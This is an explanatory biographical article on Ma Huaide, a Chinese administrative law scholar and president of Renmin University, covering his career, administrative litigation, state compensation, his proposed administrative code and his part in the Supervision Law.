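# Ma Huaide: administrative law scholar and university president

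## Who is Ma Huaide, and what posts has Ma held?

Ma Huaide (马怀德, born October 1965) is a Chinese scholar of administrative law and the president of Renmin University of China, a state university in Beijing. He is also deputy secretary of its Communist Party committee. He took up both posts in November 2025, after six and a half years as president of China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), the Beijing law university where he had earned his doctorate and then spent his career. He still held both posts a year later, when People's Daily Online reported on a forum of university presidents where he spoke about AI and the humanities (孙, 2026, *马怀德：推动人工智能与人文社会科学双向赋能*).

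### Administrative law and law-based government

Administrative law governs what government bodies may do to people, what procedures they must follow, and how people can challenge them. Suppose a city's market bureau fines a shop owner 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) for selling a few packets of out-of-date biscuits. Because the bureau imposes the fine itself, without going to a criminal court, the fine is an administrative penalty. Administrative law determines whether the bureau had the power to fine anyone for this offence, whether its officials had to hear the owner's side first, and whether the fine is out of proportion to the offence. An owner who thinks the bureau got any of this wrong can ask for an official review or sue the bureau. Such a lawsuit is called administrative litigation, the subject of Ma's doctorate. If the bureau had unlawfully shut the shop and the stock had rotted,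 the owner might also claim state compensation, which the state owes when its bodies or officials unlawfully cause harm in using public power.

The problem is real in China, though the fine in this example is invented. In the introduction to his book *政府何以法治* (roughly, "How does government come under the rule of law?"), Ma lists heavy punishment for small faults among the abuses still reported in the press. The introduction appears in a CUPL notice, *法治政府建设的中国方案* (中国政法大学, 2025).

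The book's subject is law-based government (法治政府), the official Chinese goal that government act within powers and procedures set by law. Ma traces the idea from the Administrative Litigation Law, which the national legislature passed in April 1989 and which let ordinary people take a dispute with a government body to court. Ma writes that it had an enormous effect on social attitudes. A State Compensation Law followed in 1994 and an Administrative Penalty Law in 1996. In its 1993 annual work report, the government first told all levels of government to administer according to law, and in its 2004 report it first named law-based government as a goal. Since 2015 the Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, have issued five-year plans for reaching it.

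Ma's use of "rule of law" may differ from what readers know from elsewhere. His first lesson from this history is that legal construction must keep to the leadership of the Communist Party, which he calls the fundamental reason for the progress so far. The goal concerns how officials use power under that leadership. Within those terms, Ma can be blunt about failure. He cites a sample of court cases over administrative coercion, the use of force by government bodies against people or property, in which judges found nothing unlawful in only 42.16% of the official acts. For forced demolitions, the figure was 13.12%. The sample includes only cases that people took to court, so it can't show what share of all demolitions break the law. Ma acknowledges the sample's limits but still thinks the numbers warrant a high degree of alarm.

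### From Peking University to the head of CUPL

Ma comes from Xunhua, a county in Qinghai province in north-west China, according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Ma Huaide*. The university biographies give no birthplace, but they confirm the main degrees. *Huaide Ma* (2025), from China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), lists a bachelor's degree in law from Peking University in 1988 and a doctorate from CUPL in 1993. The encyclopedia entry also lists a CUPL master's degree in constitutional and administrative law in 1990, which CUPL's biography omits.

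CUPL describes Ma as China's first doctor of administrative litigation law. CUPL has an interest in the claim because it awarded the degree, but the claim is easy to believe, since the statute that created the modern form of these lawsuits was only four years old when Ma finished. The encyclopedia entry lists the doctorate as one in procedural law, the wider field that includes administrative litigation. CUPL's claim is limited to administrative litigation and doesn't extend to administrative law as a whole.

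The encyclopedia entry is the main source for the next part of Ma's career. Ma started as a lecturer in CUPL's Institute of Legal System and rose to full professor, also serving as the institute's deputy director on the way. CUPL made him deputy head of its research centre for procedural law in 2001, dean of the law school in 2002 and a vice president in 2006. For these posts the entry cites Chinese press reports on his two later presidencies, including one from May 2019 on the Party's news site, so the dates probably come from official career summaries. CUPL's biography adds that he was a visiting scholar at Yale, Boston University, Sydney and Melbourne, but gives no dates.

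The China Administrative Law Research Association (CALRA), the national body for scholars in Ma's field, elected Ma president at its first representative assembly on 20 and 21 October 2012, according to *Ma Huaide Is Elected President of the CALRA* (2012), published by China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL). More than 300 people attended, including some from the Supreme People's Court. CUPL listed Ma as a vice president of the university at the time. In 2021, according to the encyclopedia, he also became a vice president of the China Law Society, the official national association of legal scholars and practitioners.

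Ma became president of China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) between 7 and 22 May 2019. On 7 May he sat in on a meeting of the university's China-America Law Institute, and CUPL's *Ma Huaide observes and guides College primary-level teaching unit activity* (2019) still called him vice president. The press reports of his promotion listed in the encyclopedia entry are dated 22 May. His predecessor, the international lawyer Huang Jin, who had come from Wuhan University to become president, left in April, according to another encyclopedia entry, *Huang Jin (jurist)*. Ma had by then been a vice president for about thirteen years, ten of them under Huang.

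CUPL matters in Chinese law because of whom it teaches. In *Greetings from the President*, a welcome message from his time in office and partly an advertisement, Ma put the university's graduates at more than 300,000 over 70 years and listed work on national legislation among its achievements. CUPL also trains people who already work in the courts. In October 2026, the High People's Court of Hainan, the island province in the far south, agreed with CUPL to set up a joint base for teaching law to senior officials, and a CUPL course for Hainan court staff opened at the same ceremony, according to *海南高院与中国政法大学共建领导干部法治教育合作基地* (2026), a report on 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua. Whoever leads CUPL is therefore responsible for training court staff as well as students.

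### Where the biographies disagree

Official accounts of Ma's career differ in places, most visibly on the number of books. Renmin University of China's English biography, *Ma Huaide*, gives "over twenty", written alone or with others. China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) gave the same figure in its 2025 biography and in an earlier one, *Huaide Ma* (2022). The Chinese notice for Ma's 2025 book gives more than forty. Both counts include co-authored works, so a stricter way of counting doesn't obviously explain the gap. More likely, the English texts repeat an old number, since CUPL's 2022 and 2025 versions match almost line for line. None of these sources includes a full list of titles, so "more than forty" is only the better guess.

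The number of laws varies even more widely. Renmin names two that Ma helped to draft, CUPL names five, and the figure in the Chinese notice is more than a hundred laws and regulations drafted or revised. In a smaller slip, CUPL credited a prize for young teachers to the Huo Yingdong Foundation in 2022 and to the Ho Leung Ho Lee Foundation in 2025. These are two different Hong Kong charities, and a translator probably confused them.

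In March 2025 CUPL still listed Ma as president of the administrative law research association, but Renmin's biography, which dates from after his move, does not mention the post. He may have given it up, or Renmin may have shortened the list. Renmin University of China's *Ma Huaide delivers keynote speech at 2025 China Rule of Law Forum* (2026) still describes him as vice-president of the China Law Society and chair of its academic committee.

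### The move to Renmin University

News of Ma's move to Renmin came out on 28 November 2025, according to the dates of the Xinhua and Caixin reports cited in the encyclopedia entry. In a notice on 3 December, the State Council named Ma president of Renmin, at vice-ministerial level, replacing Lin Shangli (Xinhua, *China's State Council appoints, removes officials*, 2025). Lin had held the job for a little over three years (Xinhua, *China's State Council appoints, removes officials*, 2022). The encyclopedia entry's summary box lists October 2025 as the end of Ma's time at CUPL, but gives no source for that date.

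Renmin is a broader university than CUPL, and its ties to the Party predate the People's Republic. In 1937, soon after full-scale war with Japan began, the Party's Central Committee asked six people to set up a school in Yan'an, the Party's wartime base. The China Youth Daily reporter 马 (2026) writes in *人民有大学* that most students stayed only a few months before leaving for the front. Mergers in 1939 and 1948 enlarged the school, and in December 1949 the new government decided, on a proposal from the Party's Politburo, to use it as the basis for Renmin University. The social sciences have been the university's core since the 1950s.

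Senior posts in China carry a rank in the state hierarchy, and "vice ministerial level" in the notice means that the president of Renmin ranks with a deputy minister. The head of CUPL does not hold that rank, so the move was a promotion for Ma. Caixin, a business magazine, used the word "promoted" (升任) in its headline.

### How a university president gets the job

Chinese public universities do not choose their own presidents. For a university of Renmin's rank, the process has two visible steps, approval by the Party's central leadership and then appointment by the State Council, China's cabinet. At Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, the Party leadership approved Tang Hongwu as president and deputy Party secretary. An official from the Central Organization Department, the Party body in charge of senior personnel, announced the decision at a meeting of the university's teachers and officials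 on 3 July 2026, where a deputy education minister and the provincial Party's personnel chief also spoke, according to 新华网's *唐洪武同志任中山大学校长* (2026). A week later the State Council appointed Tang president, as 新华社's *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026) reported. The State Council's notice covers only the presidency because it has no say over the deputy secretary's post, which belongs to the Party.

Ma's appointment followed the same order, with the cabinet's notice coming five days after the news of Party approval, so sources can correctly date his presidency to either November or December. Renmin had been through the first step before. In November 2015, a deputy head of the Organization Department came to the campus to announce that Liu Wei, then executive vice president of Peking University, would be its president, according to Renmin University of China's *Professor LIU Wei, Former Executive Vice President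 of PKU, Appointed New President* (2015).

At many other universities, a body one level lower appoints the president. In September 2026 the Party group of the Ministry of Education, the committee of Party members that leads the ministry, announced a new president for the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing (新华网, *吴卫星任对外经济贸易大学校长*, 2026). The notice doesn't mention vice-ministerial rank.

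### President and Party secretary

A president appointed in this way is subordinate to the university's Party committee. Renmin's charter, which the university adopted with the ministry's approval (中国人民大学, 2013), makes the president responsible for running the university under the leadership of the committee, which it calls the "leading core". The committee, chaired by the Party secretary, decides major matters of reform, teaching, research and administration. The president is the university's legal representative and head of administration, and manages the budget, the hiring and dismissal of teachers, and daily business.

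To open a new school within the university, for example, the president draws up a plan. The Party committee discusses it, decides whether to create the school, and chooses its head. The president then formally appoints the head and makes sure the school runs.

The voting rules also differ. The Party committee needs four-fifths of its members present and more than half the votes to pass anything. For major questions and appointments, it votes by ballot and needs more than two-thirds. The president's executive meeting has the same quorum and normally follows the majority, but a president who thinks the majority is wrong can send the matter back for more discussion or decide it alone, as long as the minutes record the majority's view. So on paper, Ma has more freedom to decide matters in his own meeting than the secretary has in the committee, though his meeting handles a narrower range of business.

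As deputy secretary, Ma belongs to the Party leadership that directs his work as president. The secretary is Zhang Donggang, whose office Renmin's leadership page puts above the president's. Both men spoke at the university's ceremony for new students on 6 September 2026, which 胡 (2026) covered for a national education newspaper in *中国人民大学2026—2027学年开学典礼在通州校区举行*. Zhang talked about the anniversaries of the Party and the Long March, the Red Army's retreat of 1934 to 1936. Ma talked about the new campus, where undergraduates and postgraduates were moving in together for the first time, and then, like Zhang, asked the students for loyalty to the Party.

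## What has Ma contributed to administrative law?

Long before he became a university president, Ma wrote about suing government bodies that break the law and claiming compensation from them. Both were new in China when he started. *中国行政法の基本構造に関する観察* (2026), a Japanese-language survey of Chinese administrative law by Wang Guisong of Renmin University, opens with a view common in the continental European tradition, that a country without administrative litigation has no administrative law. By that measure, the Chinese field is young. A trial civil procedure law of 1982 let courts hear disputes with government bodies only where another statute provided for it. The Administrative Litigation Law of 1989 created a general right to sue.

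### Suing a government body

The shop owner fined 50,000 yuan for out-of-date biscuits can clearly sue, because the owner has to pay the fine. Since a 2014 amendment, Article 25 of the Administrative Litigation Law has also allowed anyone else with an "interest" (利害关系) in the decision to sue, but it is often hard to tell who has one. For example, it may be unclear whether a family has an interest when a city approves a factory next door. In a 2017 case brought by Liu Guangming, the Supreme People's Court borrowed a German test, the protective norm theory. The judge asks whether the purpose of the law under which the city approved the factory includes protecting people in the family's position. If the law protects only the public at large, the family can't sue.

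Ma has reservations about this test. In *关照时代命题的行政法学* (2022), a review of a year of research, he and Li Ce, then a colleague at CUPL, warn against copying the German theory. They would count the Litigation Law itself, and the court's interpretations of it, among the laws that protect individuals. That would probably let more people into court, since the Litigation Law exists to protect people against officials in general.

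Since 2017 prosecutors have also been able to sue a government body on the public's behalf, for example when an environment bureau lets a factory pollute a river. Ma and Li Huai's review *聚焦行政权力规范运行的行政法学* (2020) records complaints that the statute named only four fields for such suits, and a proposal to let individuals and organisations bring them too. On 6 November 2026 the national legislature's standing committee passed a separate law on prosecutors' public-interest suits, according to 人民网's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026).

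Courts can review a failure to act and most decisions aimed at a particular person or company, including fines, refused licences, seizures, the taking of land and, since 2014, some government contracts. They can't review acts of national defence or diplomacy, a government body's personnel decisions about its own staff, or regulations that apply to everyone. But if the market bureau fined the shop under a lower-level policy document, the owner can ask the court to examine that document along with the fine. A judge who finds the document unlawful will refuse to rely on it and send advice to the body that issued it, but can't strike it down. Wang Chunye, one of the scholars in Ma and Li Huai's review, wants courts to have the power to rule on such documents.

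At trial, the government bears the burden of proof. The bureau must produce its evidence and the rules it relied on. If it misses the deadline without good reason, the court treats it as having no evidence. The bureau can't collect new evidence from the owner once the case has begun. A plaintiff who also wants compensation normally has to prove the loss, but if the bureau made that impossible, for example by bulldozing a house with everything in it, the bureau bears the burden instead.

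When a plaintiff wins, the court can cancel the decision and tell the bureau to decide again, order it to do something it has neglected, or order it to pay. The court can also change the size of an obviously improper fine, so it could cut the shop's 50,000 yuan to, say, 2,000. But if cancelling a decision would seriously harm the public interest, or if the bureau made only a minor procedural mistake, the court declares the decision unlawful and leaves it in force. The court also only declares the decision unlawful when there is nothing left to cancel, for example because a house has already been demolished.

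### What the state owes

The owner of that house can seek compensation under the State Compensation Law of 1994, which Ma helped to draft. His book on the law, *国家赔偿法的理论与实务* (roughly, "State compensation law in theory and practice"), came out the same year.

In *論國家對受害人親屬的精神損害賠償* (2014), Chen Shi and Zhao Xuan divide state compensation into administrative and judicial. Administrative compensation covers harm done in day-to-day government, such as an unlawful fine, closure or seizure, or a beating by an official. Judicial compensation covers harm done by the police in criminal investigations, and by prosecutors, courts and prisons. Chen and Zhao's main example is She Xianglin, whom a court convicted of murdering his wife. He went free after eleven years, when she turned up alive.

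However, the state does not pay compensation for every unlawful day in custody. *刑事赔偿范围* (2019), a Sun Yat-sen University course text, explains that when the police had grounds to detain someone but held them too long, the state pays only if the police later drop the case, prosecutors decline to charge, or a court acquits, so someone who is convicted gets nothing for the extra days.

The claimant applies first to the body that caused the harm. Until 2010, that body had to confirm it had acted unlawfully before the claim could go further, which gave it a reason to refuse. An amendment that year removed this step. Compensation comes from the public budget. In administrative cases, the body must then recover some or all of it from officials who acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

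For lost liberty, the sum is a flat daily rate equal to the national average daily wage of the previous year. Yang (2026), in *Procuratorates raise daily State compensation standard for personal freedom violations*, gives the current rate as 495.94 yuan, in force since 18 May 2026. Suppose the police hold someone for 100 days without legal grounds and then drop the case. The calculation is

495.94 yuan × 100 days = 49,594 yuan,

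or about $7,300. The notice that Yang reports is addressed to procuratorates, the prosecutors' offices, but the statute sets the same wage standard for every body. In 2025 the courts' rate, published in the Supreme People's Court's *SPC announces updated compensation standard for infringement of citizens' personal liberty* (2025), was the same as the procuratorates' to the last cent, at 475.52 yuan.

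The formula pays detainees more than the average wage for their time in custody. The daily rate is the average annual wage of urban employees outside the private sector, 129,441 yuan in 2025, divided by 261, roughly the number of weekdays in a year. The state pays this rate for every day in custody, including weekends. For 100 days, a detainee receives some 14,000 yuan more than the average employee, who would earn about 35,500 yuan.

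But the payment doesn't depend on the detainee's own earnings. A surgeon and a student get the same 49,594 yuan, with nothing extra for a lost job, a missed contract or a lawyer's bill. Property damage requires a separate claim, which generally covers only direct losses, not the profits a shop would have made.

Compensation for mental suffering is separate too. The 2010 amendment added it to the law, according to CECC's *State Compensation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), a translation hosted by a US congressional commission. The state owes money for mental suffering only when the consequences are serious. Under a 2021 Supreme People's Court interpretation, six months in custody counts as serious if the person turns out to be innocent or the prosecution ends. A hundred days is not enough, so this detainee would have to show something more, such as a diagnosed mental disorder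 or severe damage to family or career. The payment would then normally be at most half the liberty sum, here 24,797 yuan. Otherwise the detainee can expect an apology and steps to restore their reputation.

Critics have long called the daily rate too low. In 2017 it was 258.9 yuan. The South China Morning Post's *Time really is money for China's top court* put compensation for a full year of wrongful imprisonment at about 94,500 yuan and reported complaints that this was stingy. Legal experts still called the rate inadequate in Caixin Global's *Price of Freedom Rises (Slightly)* (2018). The rate has nearly doubled since 2017, but only because wages have. Compensation for a day of lost liberty is still one average day's pay, which is what the critics objected to.

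### Forty years in four stages

Ma has also written the history of these institutions. *40 Years of the Rule of Administrative Law* (Ma and Kong, 2018) divides the period since China began its market reforms in 1978 into four stages. In the first, administrative law recovered. In the second, it grew rapidly, driven by new statutes. In the third, governing the country by law became basic policy, and attention turned to whether officials administered according to law. In the fourth and present stage, the country is supposed to build law-based government and the rest of the legal order as one project.

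Kong Xiangwen, the co-author, taught law at another Beijing university. Ma and Kong list theory, institutions and public awareness among the areas that improved over the forty years. They call for legislation in key areas, better enforcement, and more respect for law among leading officials at every level.

The introduction to Ma's later book, *政府何以法治*, also divides the history into four stages, but the stages are different. Ma starts in 1949 and puts the breaks at 1978, 1997 and 2012, so his second stage seems to cover the first two in the 2018 article. Party congresses were held in 1997 and 2012. Ma tells this history largely through the Party's decisions and the statutes that followed them, and gives less attention to the people who brought the lawsuits. This approach fits his claim that Party leadership explains the progress.

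The book collects Ma's published papers, revised and updated. Overall, it argues that China has finished the early work of putting a framework in place and must now make the rules take effect. In the introduction, Ma gives examples of rules that are not taking effect. Reforms abolished many official approvals, but some offices brought them back as compulsory "filings". New regulations require public participation and expert advice before major decisions, but officials treat these steps as formalities.

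Ma supports this with a 2023 assessment of Chinese cities by CUPL's own institute for law-based government. The ten highest-scoring cities were all in the richer east. The average law enforcement score across a hundred cities fell by 9.92% in a year, while the gap between the best and worst widened by 12.23%. Ma concludes that enforcement had become visibly less steady, at least on these measures. In the assessment's sample of disputes over ordinary contracts, government bodies won 85.01% of the cases they brought but only 26.72% of those brought against them. Ma puts this down to broken promises, including new officials' refusal to honour what their predecessors signed.

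### Can the courts do the job?

In the sampled cases, judges were willing to rule against the government, which doesn't fit the familiar criticism that Chinese courts side with it. In the forced demolition cases from the same assessment, judges also seldom cleared the officials. The figures don't measure how many people the courts turned away, how many never tried to sue, or what the winners got.

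The criticism about independence is harder to answer. Chinese courts openly work under the Party. In the Supreme People's Court's work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), the court's president, Zhang Jun, lists upholding the Party's "absolute leadership" (绝对领导) among the principles that guided the courts in 2025. When the local Party leadership wants land cleared, a judge who sides with the householder is ruling against people in the same chain of command. Ma accepts Party leadership as a condition of legal reform, so he won't propose courts outside it. But he concedes in the introduction to his book that, although people have begun to turn from petitioning officials to using the law, official review and lawsuits still don't work smoothly enough or have people's full confidence. He adds that some local governments pay complainants to keep quiet.

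His remedies are institutional, and one concerns the official review that the shop owner could seek before going to court. In a 2021 article, which Ma and Li Ce summarise in their review, Ma argued for moving most of these reviews from individual departments to fewer bodies, so that similar cases get similar results. He also wanted to stop provincial governments and ministries from reviewing their own decisions, and thought the system should eventually move towards separate administrative courts. A revised law in force since January 2024 concentrated most reviews in local governments, but it still lets provincial governments review their own decisions.

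Ma would also repeal a 2014 reform that makes a reviewing body a co-defendant, alongside the office that made the decision, if it upholds the decision and the citizen then sues. The rule was meant to stop reviewers from approving decisions without scrutiny. Critics cited in the 2020 review say that it costs too much and keeps officials busy without settling disputes. Xiong Zhanglin, who defends the rule, replies that bureaucratic habits haven't changed enough to do without it, and that repeal could weaken people's confidence in the review system. Ma and Li Ce favor repeal because they think performance targets and structural reform can achieve the same gains.

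### One code for all of government?

Although Ma was China's first doctor of administrative litigation, he and Li Ce say in the same 2022 review that their field should pay less attention to lawsuits and more to administration itself. Lawsuits are limited because courts step in after the harm, one case at a time. Ma's larger ambition is a single law that would set out in advance how every official should act.

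China has detailed statutes for penalties, licences and coercion. Ma is proud of these "little codes", as he calls them, but in his book's introduction he complains that the field has no general law at its base and no systematic rules for taking property or charging official fees. An official who fines a shop must follow the Administrative Penalty Law, but has much less to follow when charging it a fee.

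The idea entered official plans after China adopted its Civil Code in 2020. That November, Xi Jinping called for codes in other fields that were ready for them. In April 2021, the legislature's annual plan listed an environmental code, an education code and a basic administrative code for study, as Yang Weidong of CUPL recounts in *基本行政法典的确立、定位与架构* (2021). Yang outlines an administrative code in six parts, from general provisions and the organisation of government to supervision and remedies.

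Ma and Li Ce count six proposals for what the law should contain, and scholars mainly disagree about whether it should cover procedure alone. A procedure law would set rules for matters such as notice, hearings and giving reasons. Ye Bifeng thinks this is the only realistic option, because nobody can yet codify the rest. Wang Wanhua wants a basic code but would build it around procedure, partly because China has more existing statutes to draw on there. Ma and Li reply that the procedural approach is too foreign in character and too narrow for China. They want a law that covers both substance and procedure and sets minimum standards for everything government does. For land, it would include rules on when officials may take it and what they owe for it, as well as whom they must consult.

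Ma makes his full case for an administrative code in *中国行政法典的时代需求与制度供给* (2022). He argues that a code would complete the system of legal rules and better protect people's rights, and that the conditions are in place: a political decision by the Party and the state, a body of existing statutes, years of scholarship, and the experience of the Civil Code and of other countries. He proposes a basic code of general rules, with separate statutes continuing to govern particular fields. He and Li Ce suggest gathering the existing statutes in those fields into a compilation rather than codifying them in the same way.

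A political decision to study something supports Ma's case less than he suggests, and foreign experience is mixed. West Germany had much the same argument after the war, as Yan Yizhou describes in *德国《联邦行政程序法》的源起、论争与形成*. Most German scholars opposed any code, while most officials and practitioners wanted one. The federal government settled on a procedure act, passed in 1976, because it hoped to simplify administration and save money, and because a code of general administrative law faced too many political and legal obstacles. Germany, whose legal theory Chinese scholars borrow freely, thus tried for roughly the kind of code Ma wants but ended up with a procedure act, the option he rejects.

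Some scholars in China have doubts too. Li Longxian, in *行政总则法的生成逻辑* (2024), warns against rushing, using the old Chinese image of a farmer who pulls on seedlings to make them grow. Li would first identify the principles that existing statutes share, then build a general law on them. Ma and Li Ce admit that scholars agree much more on the need for a code than on whether it is feasible or what it should contain. They list as open questions whether it should cover the internal workings of government, all types of official act, and remedies such as lawsuits.

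The code still has support. Guan Baoying's *论行政基本法典制定对《民法典》立法技术的吸收* (2024) lists a basic administrative law among the national legislature's plans and describes support for a code as the mainstream view among scholars. Li Ce, Ma's co-author, was still urging the legislature to start soon in *中国行政法典的宪法基础* (2025). But the environmental code has moved fastest of the three in the 2021 plan. Its draft went before the full legislature in March 2026, a stage Ma's administrative code had not reached. China Daily's *China's environmental code* (2026) described the environmental code at the time as the second Chinese law to be called a "code", after the Civil Code.

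## How has Ma taken part in lawmaking and official advice?

Ma can argue for an administrative code, but he can't submit one to the national legislature. The National People's Congress (NPC), which meets once a year, and its standing committee, which meets every couple of months, pass China's laws. The committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, a permanent office, does much of the drafting. On the largest questions, the Party leadership decides first. When Li Jianguo, then a vice-chair of the standing committee, presented the draft Supervision Law in June 2017, he described the reform behind it in his official explanation as a major decision of the Party's central leadership, and writing the law as a task for the legislature.

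### How scholars get a hearing

Scholars usually take part after the decision to make a law and before the vote on it. Some write whole drafts. In 1986 a group under Jiang Ping of CUPL tried to outline a general administrative law, gave up, and wrote a trial version of what became the Administrative Litigation Law. Others publish drafts without an official request, as a group of legal academics did with an AI law in March 2024. More often, the drafters ask scholars to comment on a text, or an official body commissions research. A research plan in a symposium in the journal 环球法律评论 (Global Law Review) included proposals for the Supervision Law and for amending the Constitution, to be sent "for reference" (参考) to central decision-makers, who can ignore such work.

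Drafters also hear from many people at once, which makes it hard to trace a clause to any one adviser. The Japanese lawyer 白出博之 reports in *中国行政訴訟法の改正条文等について* that between 2012 and 2014, while revising the Administrative Litigation Law, drafters made three study visits to Japan and attended two seminars in China with Japanese specialists.

Ma has also had personal contact with legislative officials. In November 2011 Chen Sixi, vice-chair of an NPC committee, lectured at CUPL's institute for law-based government, which Ma then headed. Chen had earlier run an office in the Legislative Affairs Commission and worked on the Legislation Law. According to CUPL's account, Ma gave him an adjunct professor's certificate before the talk.

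### The laws in Ma's biographies

The encyclopedia entry credits Ma with helping to draft five national laws: the State Compensation Law (1994), the Administrative Penalty Law (1996), the Legislation Law (2000), the Administrative Licensing Law (2003) and the Administrative Coercion Law (2011). The Legislation Law determines which bodies may make which kinds of rules. The Administrative Licensing Law limits when officials may require a permit, and the Administrative Coercion Law limits when they may seize goods, freeze accounts or demolish buildings.

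According to CUPL's 2025 notice, Ma took part in drafting or revising about a hundred laws and regulations, while Renmin's biography refers to "several important laws." Both could be right, because CUPL counts regulations as well as laws, and revisions as well as first drafts. CUPL doesn't explain what counts as taking part, which could mean anything from writing a chapter to attending one meeting.

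None of these biographies describes what Ma proposed for any of the five laws, so they don't show whether any clause came from him. He probably had a junior role in the first, the State Compensation Law, because he was 28 and had held his doctorate for about a year when the legislature passed it. His influence is easier to check for the Supervision Law, because he published detailed proposals before the legislature saw a draft.

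### Lectures and advisory posts

On 20 December 2005 Ma lectured to the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Party. Ma and Shi Jichun, a law professor at Renmin, spoke about reforming government administration and improving economic law. Ma had just turned 40, which was young for a Politburo lecturer.

The lecturers had limited freedom in what they said. *党中央政治局集団学習会の内幕* (Tanaka Osamu, 2007) summarises a Chinese magazine's reporting on how the Party prepared these sessions. Preparation usually took about three months. A ministry chose the drafters and lecturers, and two central Party offices approved the final text. Lecturers had not always written the text they read out. At two or three rehearsals, officials corrected even the lecturer's volume and tone. At the session itself, the two lecturers spoke for about 40 minutes each and took questions for half an hour,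 then the Party's general secretary summed up.

According to China Brief's *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books*, the sessions were not a forum for debate or decisions, and the Party published no transcript of the scholars' remarks. The invitation shows that senior officials trusted Ma with the subject, but not what he advised or whether anyone acted on it.

Ma later lectured to the NPC Standing Committee on China's system of administrative law. The encyclopedia entry doesn't date the lecture but places it under the 13th NPC, which sat from 2018 to 2023. The committee votes on laws, but a lecturer can't introduce or amend bills.

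CUPL's notice also lists Ma as an invited adviser to the Supreme People's Court and a member of the expert advisory committee of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecutors' office. Such advisers can comment on difficult legal questions or draft interpretations, but judges and prosecutors decide the cases. The encyclopedia entry also lists earlier advisory work for the national planning agency, the housing ministry, the Fujian provincial government and Beijing's police.

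### Two seats, one with a vote

Since March 2023 Ma has been a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body, where he sits on the committee for education, science, health and sport. Members can submit proposals and question policy but can't pass laws. A ministry that receives a proposal must answer it but doesn't have to adopt it.

Ma has more formal power in Beijing's city legislature. He is a deputy to the Beijing Municipal People's Congress and vice-chair of its legislative committee, which reviews draft city regulations before the vote. These regulations can create fines for conduct that no national law punishes. Where national law already punishes something, such as selling out-of-date food, they can only add detail within the national limits. The Administrative Penalty Law doesn't let local legislatures create penalties of detention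 or loss of a business licence.

### The case for supervisory commissions

Ma's best-documented role in national lawmaking concerns supervision, the investigation of public officials for corruption and misconduct. In late 2016 the Party announced trials of supervisory commissions, a new kind of state body, in Beijing, Shanxi and Zhejiang. Ma defended the reform a few months later in *《国家监察法》的立法思路与立法重点* (2017), an article on how to draft the national supervision law.

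Ma criticized the old system because supervision offices belonged to the governments they were meant to monitor. Local governments controlled the offices' staff and money, and the offices had no authority over judges or the legislature's staff. Prosecutors handled bribery separately. Ma wanted one body to take over most of this work and oversee everyone who exercises public power, from Party officials to managers of state companies and public hospitals. It would have the same rank as the government and the courts and answer to the people's congress.

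Ma also criticises *shuanggui* (双规), the Party's practice of ordering a suspect to answer questions at a set time and place. In reality this meant secret detention. Ma credits it with breaking many large cases, but lists serious faults. The Constitution protects personal liberty and only a statute can authorise detention, but *shuanggui* rested on a Party rule. Investigators used it on people who weren't Party members, often with no fixed time limit, and some forced confessions. Ma proposed replacing it with *liuzhi* (留置), a form of detention set out in law.

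The legislature passed the Supervision Law on 20 March 2018. It had amended the Constitution nine days earlier, as Chen Mingcong notes in *從法治國精神評析中國大陸反腐機制之職權和行使*. Ma's proposals compare with the result as follows.

| Ma's proposal in 2017 | What happened in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Amend the Constitution, pass the law, then set up the commissions | The first two steps came in that order, but local commissions already existed across the country |
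| Detention for no more than three months | Three months, with one extension of up to three more |
| A collective decision to detain, and recording throughout | A collective decision by the commission's leaders, and recording of questioning and searches |
| Commissions recommend discipline and the official's own employer decides | Commissions can impose discipline themselves |
| Prosecutors can drop a case that a commission sends them | Prosecutors need approval from the level above before declining to charge |
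| No work reports to people's congresses | Congress standing committees hear reports on particular topics |
| A complaints committee, modelled on Hong Kong's | No such committee |

Some of this fits Ma's plan, but the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The rules for the 2016 trials already included *liuzhi*, and three months was roughly how long *shuanggui* lasted in practice, according to *关于我国监察体制改革的几点看法* (2017) by Ma's CUPL colleague Chen Guangzhong. On most points where the law differs from Ma's plan, the legislature gave the commissions more power, or fewer checks, than he had proposed.

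The exception is the work reports that governments and courts give to the people's congress every year, which the deputies vote on. Ma wanted to exempt the commissions because many deputies are officials whom the commissions might investigate, and because it is unclear what should happen if deputies reject a report. Chen Guangzhong thought the commissions should report as governments and courts do, though perhaps only at the national and provincial levels. The legislature's compromise is closer to Ma's position, since the commissions give no annual report to the full congress.

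### A body that people can't sue

A supervisory commission that suspects a public hospital manager of taking kickbacks can detain her for months without asking a court or a prosecutor. A shop owner can challenge a 50,000 yuan fine in court, but the manager can't bring administrative litigation over her detention because the commission is not an administrative body. If the commission finds misconduct short of a crime, it can demote her and close the case. She can ask the same commission, and then the one above it, to review the demotion, but she can't take it to court.

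In *监察措施的合法性研究*, Chen Yuefeng (2017) saw this problem before the law passed. He argued that supervision by the Party, the congress and the public is political, and that legal supervision has to come from courts. He wanted the Supervision Law to let people sue in the courts' administrative divisions over detention in cases that don't end in prosecution. He also objected to the length of detention. Ma had cited police powers as a precedent for *liuzhi*, but those powers let police hold someone for questioning for only 48 hours, and the three months for *liuzhi* is about 45 times as long. Chen proposed a limit of 15 days for misconduct and 17 to 37 days for suspected crimes, in line with existing forms of detention.

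In *法律正当程序视野下的新监察制度*, Zhang Jianwei (2017) partly blamed the terminology, arguing that calling a criminal investigation an "inquiry" and an arrest *liuzhi* let the commissions avoid the Criminal Procedure Law, including the suspect's right to a lawyer. Hong Kong's anti-corruption agency, which Ma used as a model for handling complaints, could hold suspects for only 48 hours. Human Rights Watch (2017) warned that the reform would entrench an abusive system and noted that the draft was not public at the time.

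Ma shared part of this worry. In the same article he quotes Montesquieu on the abuse of power and warns against an uncontrolled "super agency". He answers that the commissions can't prosecute or convict anyone, that prosecutors can refuse a weak case, and that the congress, the public and above all the Party watch the commissions. China Policy's *criminal procedural standards should not apply to Supervision Law* also reports that he thinks judicial bodies should supervise the commissions' decisions.

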